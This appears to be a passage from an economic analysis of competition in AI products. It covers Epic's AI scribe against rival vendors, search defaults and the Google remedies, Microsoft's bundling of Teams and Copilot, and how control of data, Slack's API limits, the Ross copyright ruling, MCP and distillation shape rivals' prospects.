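By 2025, 62% of the 2,784 US hospitals that used Epic had adopted an AI scribe. Rollins School of Public Health's *New Study Finds Nearly Two-Thirds of U.S. Hospitals Using Epic Have Adopted* reports that the three most common were Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor. More than 80% of the adopting hospitals used one of these three. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reports that adopters were larger and financially stronger than other hospitals. They could probably also afford to connect an outside product to Epic.

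Epic helped its future rivals with that work. KLAS Research (2025), a firm that interviews buyers of health software, says Epic first approached note-taking by developing integrations with vendors such as Microsoft and Abridge. When Emory Healthcare (2023) chose Abridge, an Emory executive said it was important that turning conversations into notes was "completely integrated into the Epic experience". The early success of outside vendors shows that a hospital doesn't need to buy every tool from its record vendor. But hospitals may still have insisted on integration, and Epic had no note-taking tool of its own for them to choose.

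Outpatient practices made similar choices. Pennic (2026) reports in *KLAS* that by early 2026 they increasingly preferred to buy a full suite from one company, yet 57% used an outside tool for AI note-taking.

### After Epic entered

Epic announced its own AI scribe in August 2025, released it as AI Charting on 4 February 2026, and later called it Chart with Art. At the time of the release, Abridge and Microsoft's Nuance dominated the market, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*.

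An Epic executive told TechTarget that at least seven organisations were using the tool on the day of its release. MarketScale's *Epic is turning its EHR into an AI command center*, citing Healthcare IT News, later reported more than 60. By August 2026, doctors in more than 70 specialties used it, and 11 health systems had a version for bedside nurses. Adoption grew quickly, but most of Epic's customers had not switched.

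Comments in KLAS Research's *Chart with Art Commentary* suggest that Epic won some customers before its product was as good as its rivals'. One manager called it "not a fully mature product" compared with the previous vendor's, and other customers complained of bugs and generic order suggestions. A chief medical information officer liked having the tool in the Epic suite instead of using a third party's. Another manager said a contract with an earlier vendor was about to end when Epic was ready. These are selected comments from customers who had adopted the tool, so they don't show how many hospitals considered it and declined.

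Price may have helped too. A hospital director said in KLAS Research's *Epic AI* in February 2026 that "the first year is much cheaper than year two," and added that the hospital would have to see enough value by then. Farrell and Klemperer's model predicts a low opening price followed by a higher one for a product that is costly to leave. Sellers also commonly use low opening prices to persuade people to try something new.

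The outside vendors kept winning business. In June 2026 Northwestern Medicine introduced Abridge across its whole organisation (Pennic, 2026, *Abridge Unveils AI-Native Clinician Intelligence Platform with Enterprise-Wide Northwestern Medicine Rollout*). In September the US veterans' health service, where Epic does not own the record system, selected Abridge under a contract worth up to $775.7 million (Pennic, 2026, *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract*). That selection is therefore weak evidence of how Abridge would do against Epic's own tool.

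Abridge has also become less dependent on note-taking. Abridge's *Context aware clinical intelligence extended to all partners* (2026) announced that more than 300 health systems had, since April, adopted its decision support, which uses the patient's chart to answer clinicians' questions. From August, those systems could offer it to all their clinicians, including those who didn't use Abridge to write their notes. A hospital could therefore move its notes to Epic and remain Abridge's customer. Abridge's count covers a different product from Epic's 60 organisations, so we can't use the two numbers to judge which company's scribe has more users.

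The closest thing to a comparison of integration alone comes from Mount Nittany Health, which used Microsoft's scribe. Microsoft also supplies transcription technology for Epic's tool, according to Digital Health News' *Epic announces the launch of native AI charting tool* (2025), so the two products share some technology. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems explore Epic's AI scribe*, a Mount Nittany doctor said that Epic's tool looked comparable to existing scribes and that only its price, which she expected to be similar, could stop the hospital from switching. She thought its connections to other parts of the record would eventually set it apart.

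Her reasoning suggests that integration can decide a purchase when quality and price are about equal. But she had seen only demonstrations, and Epic uses several other models as well as Microsoft's technology. The connections she wanted were also not yet available. If they let the scribe use test results and past diagnoses, its notes and suggestions could become more accurate, and the hospital would have switched for better quality as well as convenience.

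## Defaults and bundles in web search and office software

Hospitals that used Epic's sepsis model had to decide to turn it on. Other products require less of a decision because they come with a phone, a browser or an office software contract. Web search and office software provide decades of evidence on how much this can increase the use of a product that people might not have chosen themselves.

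### How a default and a bundle work

A default is the option people get if they do nothing. Google's browser, Chrome, sends searches to Google unless the user changes a setting, and Microsoft's browser, Edge, sends them to Bing. The change is free and takes a minute or so, but some people never think about making it. The economists Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, describe the result with a formula. If a share φ of users never pay attention to the choice, the alternative's market share is

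(1 − φ) × *A*

where *A* is the share of attentive users who think the alternative is enough better to justify the trouble of switching. Suppose 34% never pay attention and 15% of the rest prefer the alternative. It then gets 0.66 × 15, or about 10% of the market. People who have never used the alternative may also underrate it, which lowers *A*.

A bundle is a set of products sold at one price, and it influences buyers' choices mainly through their budgets. Suppose an insurer with 1,000 employees can get a chat tool from its office software vendor or a better one from a rival.

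| | Vendor's chat tool | Rival's chat tool |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the insurer per year | $150,000 | $220,000 |
| Price if sold separately | $60,000 | $96,000 |
| Net gain if sold separately | $90,000 | $124,000 |
| Net gain if the office suite includes the vendor's tool | $150,000 | $124,000 |

The insurer would choose the rival if it paid for each tool separately. Once the suite includes the vendor's tool, that tool costs nothing extra to use, and the rival loses even though its product is worth $70,000 more. The vendor may have raised the price of the suite to cover the tool, but the insurer pays that price whichever chat tool it uses.

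A bundle also saves work. The insurer's lawyers and security staff have already approved the vendor, so there is one contract to negotiate, and employees sign in with the accounts they already have. A buyer may reasonably accept a slightly worse tool to avoid the extra work.

### Paying Google users to try Bing

Google handles about 90% of the world's web searches. Google attributes this share to the quality of its search engine, while antitrust authorities attribute it to the contracts that make Google the default. To test these explanations, Allcott and colleagues recruited US adults in March and April 2024 through Prolific, a panel of paid survey takers. Participants used Chrome or Edge on a desktop or laptop and installed an extension that recorded their searches. Of the 1,461 who stayed for the full two months, 96% had been using Google. The researchers randomly assigned these Google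 users to groups.

| Group | What participants did | Bing's share of searches at first | Bing's share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Read how to change their bookmarks | 1% | 1% |
| Active choice | Chose a default search engine, with step-by-step help | 2% | 2.5% |
| Default change | Could earn $10 by using Bing for two days | 73% | About 40% |
| Paid switching | Could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, then made an active choice | 60% | 22% |

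The active-choice group had to consider which search engine to use and got help with the settings, yet almost everyone stayed with Google. Inattention and the trouble of switching therefore can't explain why most of them stayed. Among the few participants who had been using Bing, the same intervention raised Google's share from 4% to 18%, so requiring everyone to choose could even help Google.

Many people didn't feel strongly about leaving Google. An offer of $1 to use Bing for two weeks gave it 31% of searches. But $25 raised its share only to 74%, so a sizeable minority turned down the money to stay with Google.

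After the two weeks, a third of those who had switched chose to keep Bing. The switchers faced the same choice as the active-choice group and differed from it mainly in having used Bing. On a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to 2 (Bing is a lot better), the average rating in the main $10 group rose from −1.43 to about −0.90. Asked later why they had stayed, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. Respondents could give both reasons, so the experiment can't cleanly separate a corrected belief from a new habit.

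The default-change group shows the added effect of inattention. Nobody prompted its members to choose again after the two paid days, and Bing ended with a much larger share than in the paid-switching group. Part of that difference arose because more people accepted the two-day offer. Among those who accepted, Bing's final share was 46% in the default-change group and 35% in the paid-switching group. This 11-point gap is a rough measure of how many people would have gone back to Google if they had been asked to choose again. When asked why they still used Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, and 38% said they preferred Bing.

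### How much of Google's lead is quality

Allcott and colleagues used these results to estimate market shares in US desktop search, counting only Google and Bing. Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24% if every user paid attention, could switch without effort and knew how good both search engines were. Google would keep about three quarters of the market because people preferred it. The 13 points it would lose are due to inattention and mistaken beliefs, since the estimated effort of switching was negligible.

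In simulations, a screen asking new Chrome users to choose a search engine would add only 1.3 points to Bing's share. Making Bing the default on every browser would add 39 points but leave users worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year each, because many who strongly prefer Google would never switch back. The most promising option was to start everyone on Bing and ask them to choose later. Google's share would fall by 15 points, and users would be about as well off as before. Similarly, a vendor whose claims tool is better than its reputation might gain more from a free trial than from a place on an insurer's shortlist.

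Search users also responded weakly to quality after they had switched. For half of the people with a $10 offer, the browser extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results on each page, putting the worst links first. Participants noticed and rated Bing lower, but its share fell by only 3.4 points, and the true effect could be anywhere from zero to about 9 points. Buyers on OpenRouter responded strongly to a model's capability. Programmers there pay for output that has to work, but someone looking for a restaurant can scroll past a few bad links.

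An earlier German study, *Does it matter which search engine is used?* (2017), also found only a small difference in quality. Its 64 participants could use any search engine, and all used Google. They rated Google's results as slightly more relevant than Bing's, but the difference was not statistically significant on most measures, so Bing's results gave people no reason to switch.

The experiment has limits. Paid survey takers may care more about $10 than other people do. The default-change group had only 136 members, and nobody took part on a phone, where defaults may be harder to change. Three of the five economists had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth had consulted for Google in litigation.

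It also starts long after Google had won. Vaheesan writes that Google first beat AltaVista, Lycos and others "by making a superior tool" (*The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, 2026). This is a concession from a critic, since Vaheesan works for an institute that supports the government's case against Google. Google seems to have won the market with a better product, and defaults then made it harder for rivals to show users a comparable one.

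### What the court ordered

In August 2024 a federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly through contracts that made it the default on phones and browsers. Google was paying about $26 billion a year for that default status.

In his September 2025 remedies decision, Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome and let it keep paying Apple and others for default placement. But he banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and Google's AI assistant app, Gemini. Google may not require phone makers to install Gemini in return for a licence to its app store, or stop partners from also offering a rival's AI assistant. Default agreements can last no longer than a year. Google must also give qualified competitors some of its search data.

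Both sides appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and other partners. The states involved have asked the court to ban Google from paying for default status, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the whole verdict overturned. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," it argues in a brief quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026.

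The experiment suggests that these remedies will not get many search users to switch, since most people who can choose another search engine still don't try one. AI assistants may be different, because people formed their habits before any company controlled the defaults. In an April 2026 survey of 2,663 US consumers, about 65% of Android users said they had used ChatGPT in the past year, more than said they had used Gemini, even though Gemini comes built into Android (PYMNTS's *The AI You’re Given vs. the AI You Chose*). That default has helped Gemini reach second place.

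### Do better products overtake market leaders?

The broadest evidence that they do is *Does Quality Win?* (Tellis, Yin and Niraj, 2009). It covers 19 markets for personal computer products between 1982 and 1999, including word processors, spreadsheets, databases, web browsers and microprocessors. Most had two or three main brands. The paper measures quality using reviews in leading computer magazines such as PC Magazine and Macworld. Where a review had no numerical score, trained raters converted its wording into points on a scale from 2 to 10.

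Market leadership changed often, closely following changes in which product had the best reviews. The best products came to dominate, whether or not they entered first. In a later summary, Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2014) estimated that a better entrant needed three to five years to become dominant.

Many economists had expected otherwise because of network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it. A writer may choose the word processor her colleagues use so that they can open her files. In theory, a product that gets ahead by luck could then stay ahead of a better one. Tellis and colleagues reply that if some people choose on quality, those who copy them end up with the better product too.

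A small calculation shows when this works. Suppose a share *q* of buyers always choose the best product, and everyone else asks three colleagues and buys what most of them use. If the best product now has a share *x* of the market, then after everyone has bought again its share is

*q* + (1 − *q*)(3*x*² − 2*x*³)

where the second bracket is the chance that at least two of the three colleagues use it. Take a better product that starts with 5% of the market. If 30% of buyers judge quality for themselves, its share goes to 31%, 46% and 60% in three rounds of buying and eventually reaches 100%. If only 10% do, it stalls at about 17%. Under this rule, a better product with a small initial share takes over only if more than a ninth of buyers judge quality for themselves. Tellis and colleagues' evidence implies that computer buyers in the 1980s and 1990s were above whatever the real threshold was,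 perhaps because so many of them read the magazines.

Ratchford (2009), in *Quality May Not Win*, accepts that the evidence for software markets is compelling. Gretz and Basuroy (2013), in *Why Quality May Not Always Win*, extend the work to US video games from 1995 to 2007 and examine how the effects of quality and network size vary over a product generation's life.

Another difficulty is that Tellis and colleagues considered distribution less important than quality and network effects, and controlled for it only as far as their data allowed. Yet in the browser market they studied, Microsoft gave Internet Explorer away with Windows. If reviewers had also come to prefer Explorer, either bundling or quality could explain why it won. To learn whether bundling can beat quality, we need a case in which the bundled product was not clearly better.

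### Microsoft Teams and Slack

Slack, a workplace chat service, launched in 2014 and spread quickly, often because employees started using it before their IT department had chosen a chat tool. Microsoft released its competitor, Teams, in March 2017 and included it in its main business office suites at no extra charge. By July 2019 Teams had 13 million daily users, while Slack had reported just over 10 million at the start of that year. Teams reached 75 million in April 2020, after the pandemic had sent office workers home. Slack complained to the European Commission that July, and in December it agreed to sell itself to the software company Salesforce for $27.7 billion.

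Teams had 320 million monthly users by late 2023, the last figure Microsoft gave in a quarterly report, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results* (2026).

Bundling probably explains much, but not all, of this growth. Teams combined chat with video meetings and shared files, which suited companies that suddenly couldn't use their offices. Chat also has strong network effects inside a company, because a message is useless to a colleague who never opens the app. Once the IT department had chosen Teams for everyone, an employee who preferred Slack gained little by using it alone.

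The Commission opened a formal investigation in July 2023. That October Microsoft began selling European businesses versions of its suites without Teams, typically for €2 less per user per month. In 2024 the Commission preliminarily concluded that this did not go far enough. In September 2025 it accepted binding commitments from Microsoft and closed the case without a fine or a finding that the company had broken the law. Microsoft promised to widen the price difference between suites with and without Teams, to let competing tools work with more of its products and to let customers export their data from Teams. Most of the commitments last seven years, but those on competing tools and data exports last ten.

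The insurer with 1,000 employees gains $26,000 a year more from the bundled chat tool than from the rival, so it would switch only if the discount for giving up the bundled tool were larger than that, or about $2.17 per employee per month. A smaller discount would make the bundle optional without changing what customers buy. Even a large discount may come too late to persuade a company with eight years of messages in Teams to switch.

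### Copilot at work

Microsoft has tried a similar approach with AI. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that works inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams and can draw on a company's own emails and documents. As with a bundled product, customers can add it to an existing contract and staff can use their existing login. But the full version costs extra, and was $30 per user per month when it launched in 2023.

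In January 2026 Microsoft disclosed that it had sold 15 million Copilot seats, equal to 3.3% of its base of 450 million business subscribers (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*). By July it had sold more than 30 million, or about 6.5% of the base by the calculation of the site Microsoft 365 for IT Pros. The site noted that this came after three years of heavy promotion, and warned that large deals tend to close in the quarter that ends in June, when customers can get discounts. The base was 470 million in October (Redmond, 2026, *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results*), but Microsoft gave no new Copilot count that month (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*).

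These percentages make Copilot look weaker than it is. The base includes many frontline workers, such as shop staff, who may have little use for an assistant that drafts documents. Seats also doubled in six months, and Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) reports that daily users rose by nearly 50% in the following quarter. England's health service is giving Copilot to 505,000 staff after a trial that, according to Microsoft (2026), saved participants an average of 43 minutes a day.

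Microsoft also bundles Copilot with security products and software for managing AI agents in a new suite called E7, which sold millions of seats within months. A company that buys E7 for the security products gets Copilot without a separate decision, so future seat counts will be a weaker measure of how many customers wanted the assistant itself.

### What employees use when they can choose

A fair test would give employees free access to Copilot and either ChatGPT or Claude, and record which they opened. The surveys only approximate this. In the PYMNTS survey, 73% of people who used AI at work used ChatGPT, 55% used Gemini and 47% used Copilot. Some of them had no Copilot licence, and others may have worked for companies that blocked ChatGPT, so the ranking reflects access as well as preference.

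Companies' choices look different from their employees'. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI*, from July 2026, found that 45% of US businesses had approved or were using Copilot, compared with 48% for ChatGPT. Copilot led among companies with at least 1,000 employees. These companies have the most contracts to negotiate and the strictest security reviews, so they save the most by staying with a supplier they have already approved. But 36% of the largest companies were open to replacing a main AI platform within a year.

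The American Bazaar reports a survey in which 50.7% of the employees who responded at Meta, the American technology company, named Claude as their go-to AI tool, although Meta makes its own. Most respondents were probably technical staff, and Claude is especially popular for coding, so accountants might have answered differently.

DeskTime, which records how long employees spend in each program, found that Gemini had 14.4% of office AI time in 2026 and Claude 8.6%, with both gaining while Copilot stalled (TechRadar's *Could ChatGPT suffer Firefox's fate?* (2026)). Tracking software avoids some of the problems of surveys, but it may count a Copilot request inside Word as time spent in Word, which would help explain why DeskTime's result conflicts with Microsoft's own figures.

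Employees who choose a separate assistant often give up integration with company data. In Salesforce's *New survey finds data gap limits workplace value as AI adoption accelerates*, 76% said their preferred tools had no access to company data or the context of their work. Salesforce has an interest in this result because it sells AI that connects to such data. Still, if the figure is even roughly right, many people put up with copying and pasting to use the assistant they like.

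Being given a tool at work seems to lead some people to choose it at home too. PYMNTS found that people who used a platform at work were more likely to use it at home than people who didn't. The difference was 10 points for Copilot, the largest of any platform, and 4 points for ChatGPT, which most people were using at home anyway. This resembles what happened when Google users tried Bing, but PYMNTS did not assign the tools at random. Copilot's work users were most likely to use it at home if they were older, and unlikely to if they had a Mac, which suggests that having a Windows computer influenced their choice.

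### A bundle built on rivals' models

The preference for ChatGPT is hard to explain by model weights alone, because Copilot can use some of the same models. Microsoft offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic alongside its own, and software now routes 90% of Copilot requests according to quality, speed and cost. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in July that "every model is substitutable". *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* (Millward, 2026) quotes him describing models as "an input". Microsoft says that one of its own small models matches GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks in Excel at a much lower cost.

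Renting rivals' models protects Microsoft from falling far behind in model quality as long as OpenAI and Anthropic are willing to sell, but it does not ensure that people like the product. Someone who prefers ChatGPT to Copilot may be reacting to the harness, to how each assistant presents its answers, or to routing software that sent a hard question to a cheap model.

Copilot's record also suggests that a bundle is weaker when people can use another tool on their own. Teams benefited because colleagues need to share one chat system, but an employee can write a report with ChatGPT without anyone else changing tools. An insurer's claims tool falls somewhere between the two. Adjusters can't each choose their own because the insurer needs consistent decisions and can't have customers' medical records pasted into personal accounts. A bundled claims tool would therefore face less competition from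 inside the company than Copilot does.

Adjusters could still ignore the tool. If they follow it on half as many claims, it adds only half as much accuracy, but the vendor would report the same number of paid seats. Before renewing, the insurer should ask how many claims its adjusters decided with the tool's help.

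## Control of the data a decision needs

A log of the recommendations that adjusters followed or overruled can inform the decision to renew a contract, and the vendor can also use it to train the next version of its tool. If only one vendor sees the log, its tool may become better than rival tools that started with the same weights. Control of data can therefore produce the best tool as well as protect a mediocre one, and a market leader's tool may be the most accurate because the vendor already leads the market.

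### Facts, records and feedback

To assess a claim for a burst pipe, a claims tool needs current facts from the insurer's claims system, such as whether the customer's policy has lapsed. Data on millions of other policies can't supply those facts, and last month's copy of the customer's own policy record may be out of date.

Fine-tuning needs past records, such as 200,000 settled insurance claims with the adjusters' decisions. An insurer can hand these over in one batch, and no single record matters much because others resemble it. If one insurer refuses, another may agree.

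A vendor learns what its tool missed from the people who use it, such as when an adjuster overrules a recommendation to pay and an investigator confirms that a plumber's bill was forged. A rival can't collect these corrections until people use its tool. But the feedback is incomplete. If the insurer pays a claim at once because the tool recommended it, nobody investigates, and a successful fraud is logged as a correct decision.

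| Use of data | Insurance example | Who can supply it | What a rival can do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts for the decision | Whether the policy is in force today | The insurer's claims system | Very little |
| Records for fine-tuning | 200,000 settled claims | This insurer, another insurer or paid experts | Find or create similar records |
| Feedback from use | Recommendations that adjusters overruled | Whoever runs the tool | Win a few customers, or copy the tool's outputs |

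*The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) describes the different ways data is traded. Buyers usually license a dataset for a limited time, while the owner of a continuous feed charges for access to it. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for its users' posts, and News Corp's agreement with OpenAI is worth more than $250 million over five years. Copying data doesn't use it up, so most owners license the same data to several buyers, and none of those buyers gains a lasting lead from the licence.

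Developers that lack records can also pay experts to create them. Mercor, which arranges this kind of work, had annual recurring revenue of $450 million. If experts charged $5 to write and label a realistic insurance claim, a vendor with no customers could buy 100,000 examples for $500,000 and would have no reason to pay an insurer more for records of the same quality.

Feedback seldom has a price of its own. Users usually grant rights to it in the terms of service, in exchange for a free or subsidised product. An insurer that accepts a discount on its claims tool should check whether it is giving the vendor rights to its data in return.

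### When learning from customers protects an incumbent

*Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) distinguishes two ways in which customer data improve a product. In across-user learning, one customer's data improve the product for others. For example, data on a fraud ring that hit one insurer can help the tool catch the same ring at another. In within-user learning, a customer's own use improves the product for that customer. The tool might learn, for example, that a particular insurer accepts handwritten bills from plumbers in remote villages.

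Across-user learning helps the largest vendor win new customers, while within-user learning works like a switching cost. Within-user learning helps every vendor keep its existing customers, because they would have to teach a rival's tool from the beginning.

The strength of either effect depends on how much a tool still has to learn. Suppose that a claims tool trained on *n* thousand reviewed claims has an accuracy, in percent, of

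95 − 20/√*n*

The numbers are invented, but a curve that flattens like this is common in machine learning.

| Reviewed claims | Accuracy | Gain from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75.0% | |
| 10,000 | 88.7% | 13.7 points |
| 100,000 | 93.0% | 4.3 points |
| 1 million | 94.4% | 1.4 points |
| 10 million | 94.8% | 0.4 points |

An entrant with 10,000 claims is 5.7 points behind an incumbent with a million. With 100,000 claims, it is 1.4 points behind, and the gap could never exceed two points however many records the incumbent collected. For the larger insurer, which handles a million claims a year and loses $3 on each error, 1.4 points are worth about $41,000 a year. The entrant could make up for that with a lower price. Getting the first 100,000 claims is harder, since few insurers would buy a tool that is right 75% of the time.

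Hagiu and Wright use arguments like these in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* to conclude that people usually "grossly overestimate the advantage that data confers." Old data may also lose their value. If repair prices and fraud schemes change so quickly that only last year's claims are useful, a vendor with ten years of records is hardly better off than one that handled as many claims last year. The incumbent's advantage also shrinks if a general model can sort 90% of claims correctly before it has seen any of the insurer's records, because the records then add less accuracy.

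A lead in data lasts longest on rare cases. If one claim in 1,000 involves a particular kind of staged accident, a vendor with a million claims has 1,000 examples of it, while a vendor with 100,000 claims has only 100.

Web search follows this pattern. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2022) studied a small search engine whose results were about as good as Google's for popular queries but worse for rare ones. The researchers kept the engine's algorithm fixed and varied how much past search data it could use. The experiment confirmed that the weakness on rare queries came from a shortage of data, not a worse algorithm.

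Allcott and colleagues, who paid Google users to try Bing, expected that sharing Google's query and click data with Microsoft would have only a limited effect on Bing's market share. The two findings are compatible because Bing already has far more data than a small engine, and better results can't win over people who never try it.

Hagiu and Wright's *Data-enabled learning* argues that making an incumbent share its data may leave customers worse off. A vendor that expects to keep what it learns has a reason to charge early customers less, as does one that expects to lock them in. If rivals will get the data too, the vendor has less to gain from a low opening price. Hagiu and Wright also think that learning from data usually ties customers to a product less tightly than ordinary network effects do. An insurer doesn't need other insurers to use the same claims tool the way an employee needs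 colleagues to use the same chat service.

### Slack's limits on outside AI tools

Adjusters may discuss a suspicious builder in Slack, and an AI tool that could search their messages might connect claims that no single adjuster would. In May 2025 Slack, which Salesforce owns, changed its terms to ban outside software from exporting messages in bulk through its programming interface and to bar developers from using the messages to train large language models. Companies such as Glean, which sells a tool for searching all of a firm's documents and chats, had been copying messages into their own indexes. Salesforce said the change would protect customers' data, but it also sells AI tools that compete with Glean's.

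Slack also limited new commercial apps outside its official marketplace to one request per minute for a channel's history, with at most 15 messages per request. At that rate, an app would need about 463 days to read 10 million messages. Programs that a company wrote for its own use kept much higher limits, so an insurer with its own programmers could read its messages far faster than a new outside vendor could.

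Slack still gives rival AI tools some access to messages. In October 2025 it announced a search interface that returns relevant messages when a user asks a question. An approved tool can use the interface to look up a fact for a decision, but the tool's developer can't build a permanent store of messages to learn from.

### Access to health records

US law gives health software a stronger claim to data than a Slack app has. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 bans information blocking, which means unreasonably interfering with access to electronic health information. Developers of certified record systems risk penalties of up to $1 million per violation. They may still charge certain fees and refuse some requests on grounds such as privacy and security, so companies can disagree about whether a refusal was reasonable.

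Particle Health, a company that gathers patient records for other businesses, sued Epic in September 2024. It accused Epic of using its strength in hospital records to keep rivals out of the market for software that health insurers use to obtain those records. Epic replied that it had acted to protect patients because some of Particle's customers had requested records for purposes other than treatment. In September 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed some of the claims but let the central monopoly claims go forward, without deciding whether they were true.

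Two more suits followed that year. CureIS, which sells software to health insurers, alleged in May that Epic had obstructed its access to data and pressed shared customers to use Epic's own products. Texas sued in December and accused Epic of illegally maintaining a monopoly. Epic denies wrongdoing.

Even if Epic's opponents won, they would not be on equal terms with it, because a right to patients' data doesn't include a right to show alerts on the nurse's screen.

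### Westlaw and the Ross ruling

Court opinions are public, and Ross Intelligence had about ten million of them when it built an AI search engine for lawyers, but it also needed examples of which passages answer which legal questions. Thomson Reuters had such examples in Westlaw, its legal research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in an opinion, and link each one to the passage it came from. Thomson Reuters argued that it had refused to license this material to Ross, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*.

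Ross got its examples from a contractor, LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 training memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, with labels from "great" to "irrelevant". Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) recounts in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that the writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. The "great" passages were most often those Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. Some law firms left Westlaw for Ross, so the copied labels had helped create a real competitor.

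Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020. Ross closed its service the next year because of the cost of the litigation, long before any court had ruled on its main defence, fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. A trial judge rejected that defence in 2025, and a federal appeals court in Philadelphia agreed on 29 September 2026. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) describes the decision as the first such ruling by a US appeals court. It covers 2,243 headnotes. Judge Montgomery-Reeves emphasised that Ross had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and meant to compete with it directly.

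Ross asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on 2 December. Ross now plans to go to the Supreme Court, according to Faisal's *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (2026).

Ross's engine retrieved existing passages and wrote nothing new. The appeals court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in pending suits over generative systems, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes. A tool that sorts insurance claims also writes nothing new, so it resembles Ross's engine more than a chatbot does. Any vendor may be free to train on an insurer's own payment history if the insurer consents. But if the vendor of the insurer's claims system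 wrote a detailed guide to fraud types, a competitor that trained on that guide could face a similar suit.

The ruling didn't give Thomson Reuters control of the law itself. Thomson Reuters argued that Ross could have built its product from the public opinions it already had. Paying lawyers to write and label 25,000 questions without headnotes would have cost more and taken longer, but Ross could have done it. An outside vendor that loses its live connection to a claims system has no comparable alternative.

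### Sending the model to the data

When an insurer sends claims to a closed model, its contract commonly bars the developer from training on them, but the insurer has to trust the developer to comply. With open weights, the insurer can fine-tune the model on 200,000 settled claims without any record leaving its own machines. It also keeps the feedback and can decide whether to share it.

Customers seem to value control of their data. SiliconANGLE's *Open-weight AI models drive shift to data control* (2026) quotes Vipul Ved Prakash, chief executive of Together AI, describing "almost a stampede" towards open-weight models. He said customers adapt these models to their own data, and he reported a 10,000-fold rise in the tokens that open models process. Together AI makes its money by running open models, so he has a commercial interest in reporting strong demand. An insurer that fine-tunes a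 model on Together AI's computers still sends its records to an outside company.

Organizations can sometimes adapt closed models to their own data too. For example, hospitals tuned version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, which isn't open-weight, on their own patients' data.

Open weights give the insurer no new way to get data out of its claims system. The insurer legally owns its policy records, but a software vendor may own the system and control access to the data. If the vendor lets outside programs fetch data only once a night, a downloaded model on the insurer's own server would not have the record of a policy that lapsed this morning, while the vendor's built-in tool would have it immediately.

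Common standards make connections cheaper to build. Anthropic published the best-known one, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024, and competitors including OpenAI later adopted it. The owner of a data source runs a program called an MCP server, which lists the actions it offers, such as looking up a policy. The AI tool passes this list to its model. When the model chooses an action, the tool sends a request, and the server checks that the tool has permission and returns the result.

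Without a standard, connecting 5 AI tools to 20 data sources could take 100 connectors (5 × 20). With MCP, each tool needs one client and each source needs one server, for a total of 25 programs. A new AI tool needs only one more client to work with all 20 sources, so the standard helps entrants most.

But MCP only sets the form of a request. The owner of the claims system still decides whether to run a server, who gets credentials, what they cost and how many requests to accept. The owner can let an outside tool read a claim but not write a recommendation back. Slack announced an MCP server in the same year it banned bulk exports. Taboga lists MCP configuration, with its credentials and access policies, among switching costs, since a customer has to set these up again for a new tool.

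### Copying a closed model through its answers

Developers of closed models gather feedback from vast numbers of conversations where users correct the model, ask again or leave satisfied. Rivals can't buy this data. They may be able to get some of its value through distillation, because a closed model's answers reflect what its developer learned from those users.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. It counted more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and some 16 million exchanges. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also produce, so such accounts may be hard to spot individually. Anthropic attributed about 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot and said these exchanges targeted agentic reasoning, tool use and coding.

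Moonshot later reported its strongest results for Kimi K3 in those areas. The overlap proves little, since every developer of coding agents concentrates on the same skills. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for K3, and Taboga describes the allegations as contested and untested in court.

Taboga has doubts about copies on long tasks because a copy learns from situations the original reached, then meets different ones that its own mistakes create. Suppose a copy misreads a date on page 3 of an injury file. The original seldom makes this error, so its recorded answers contain few examples of noticing the contradiction on page 40 and going back to correct the date. The original learned to recover through reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for the results of its own attempts. Developers also hide or summarise a model's intermediate reasoning, which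 would be the most useful part to copy, and slow down accounts that seem to extract answers automatically.

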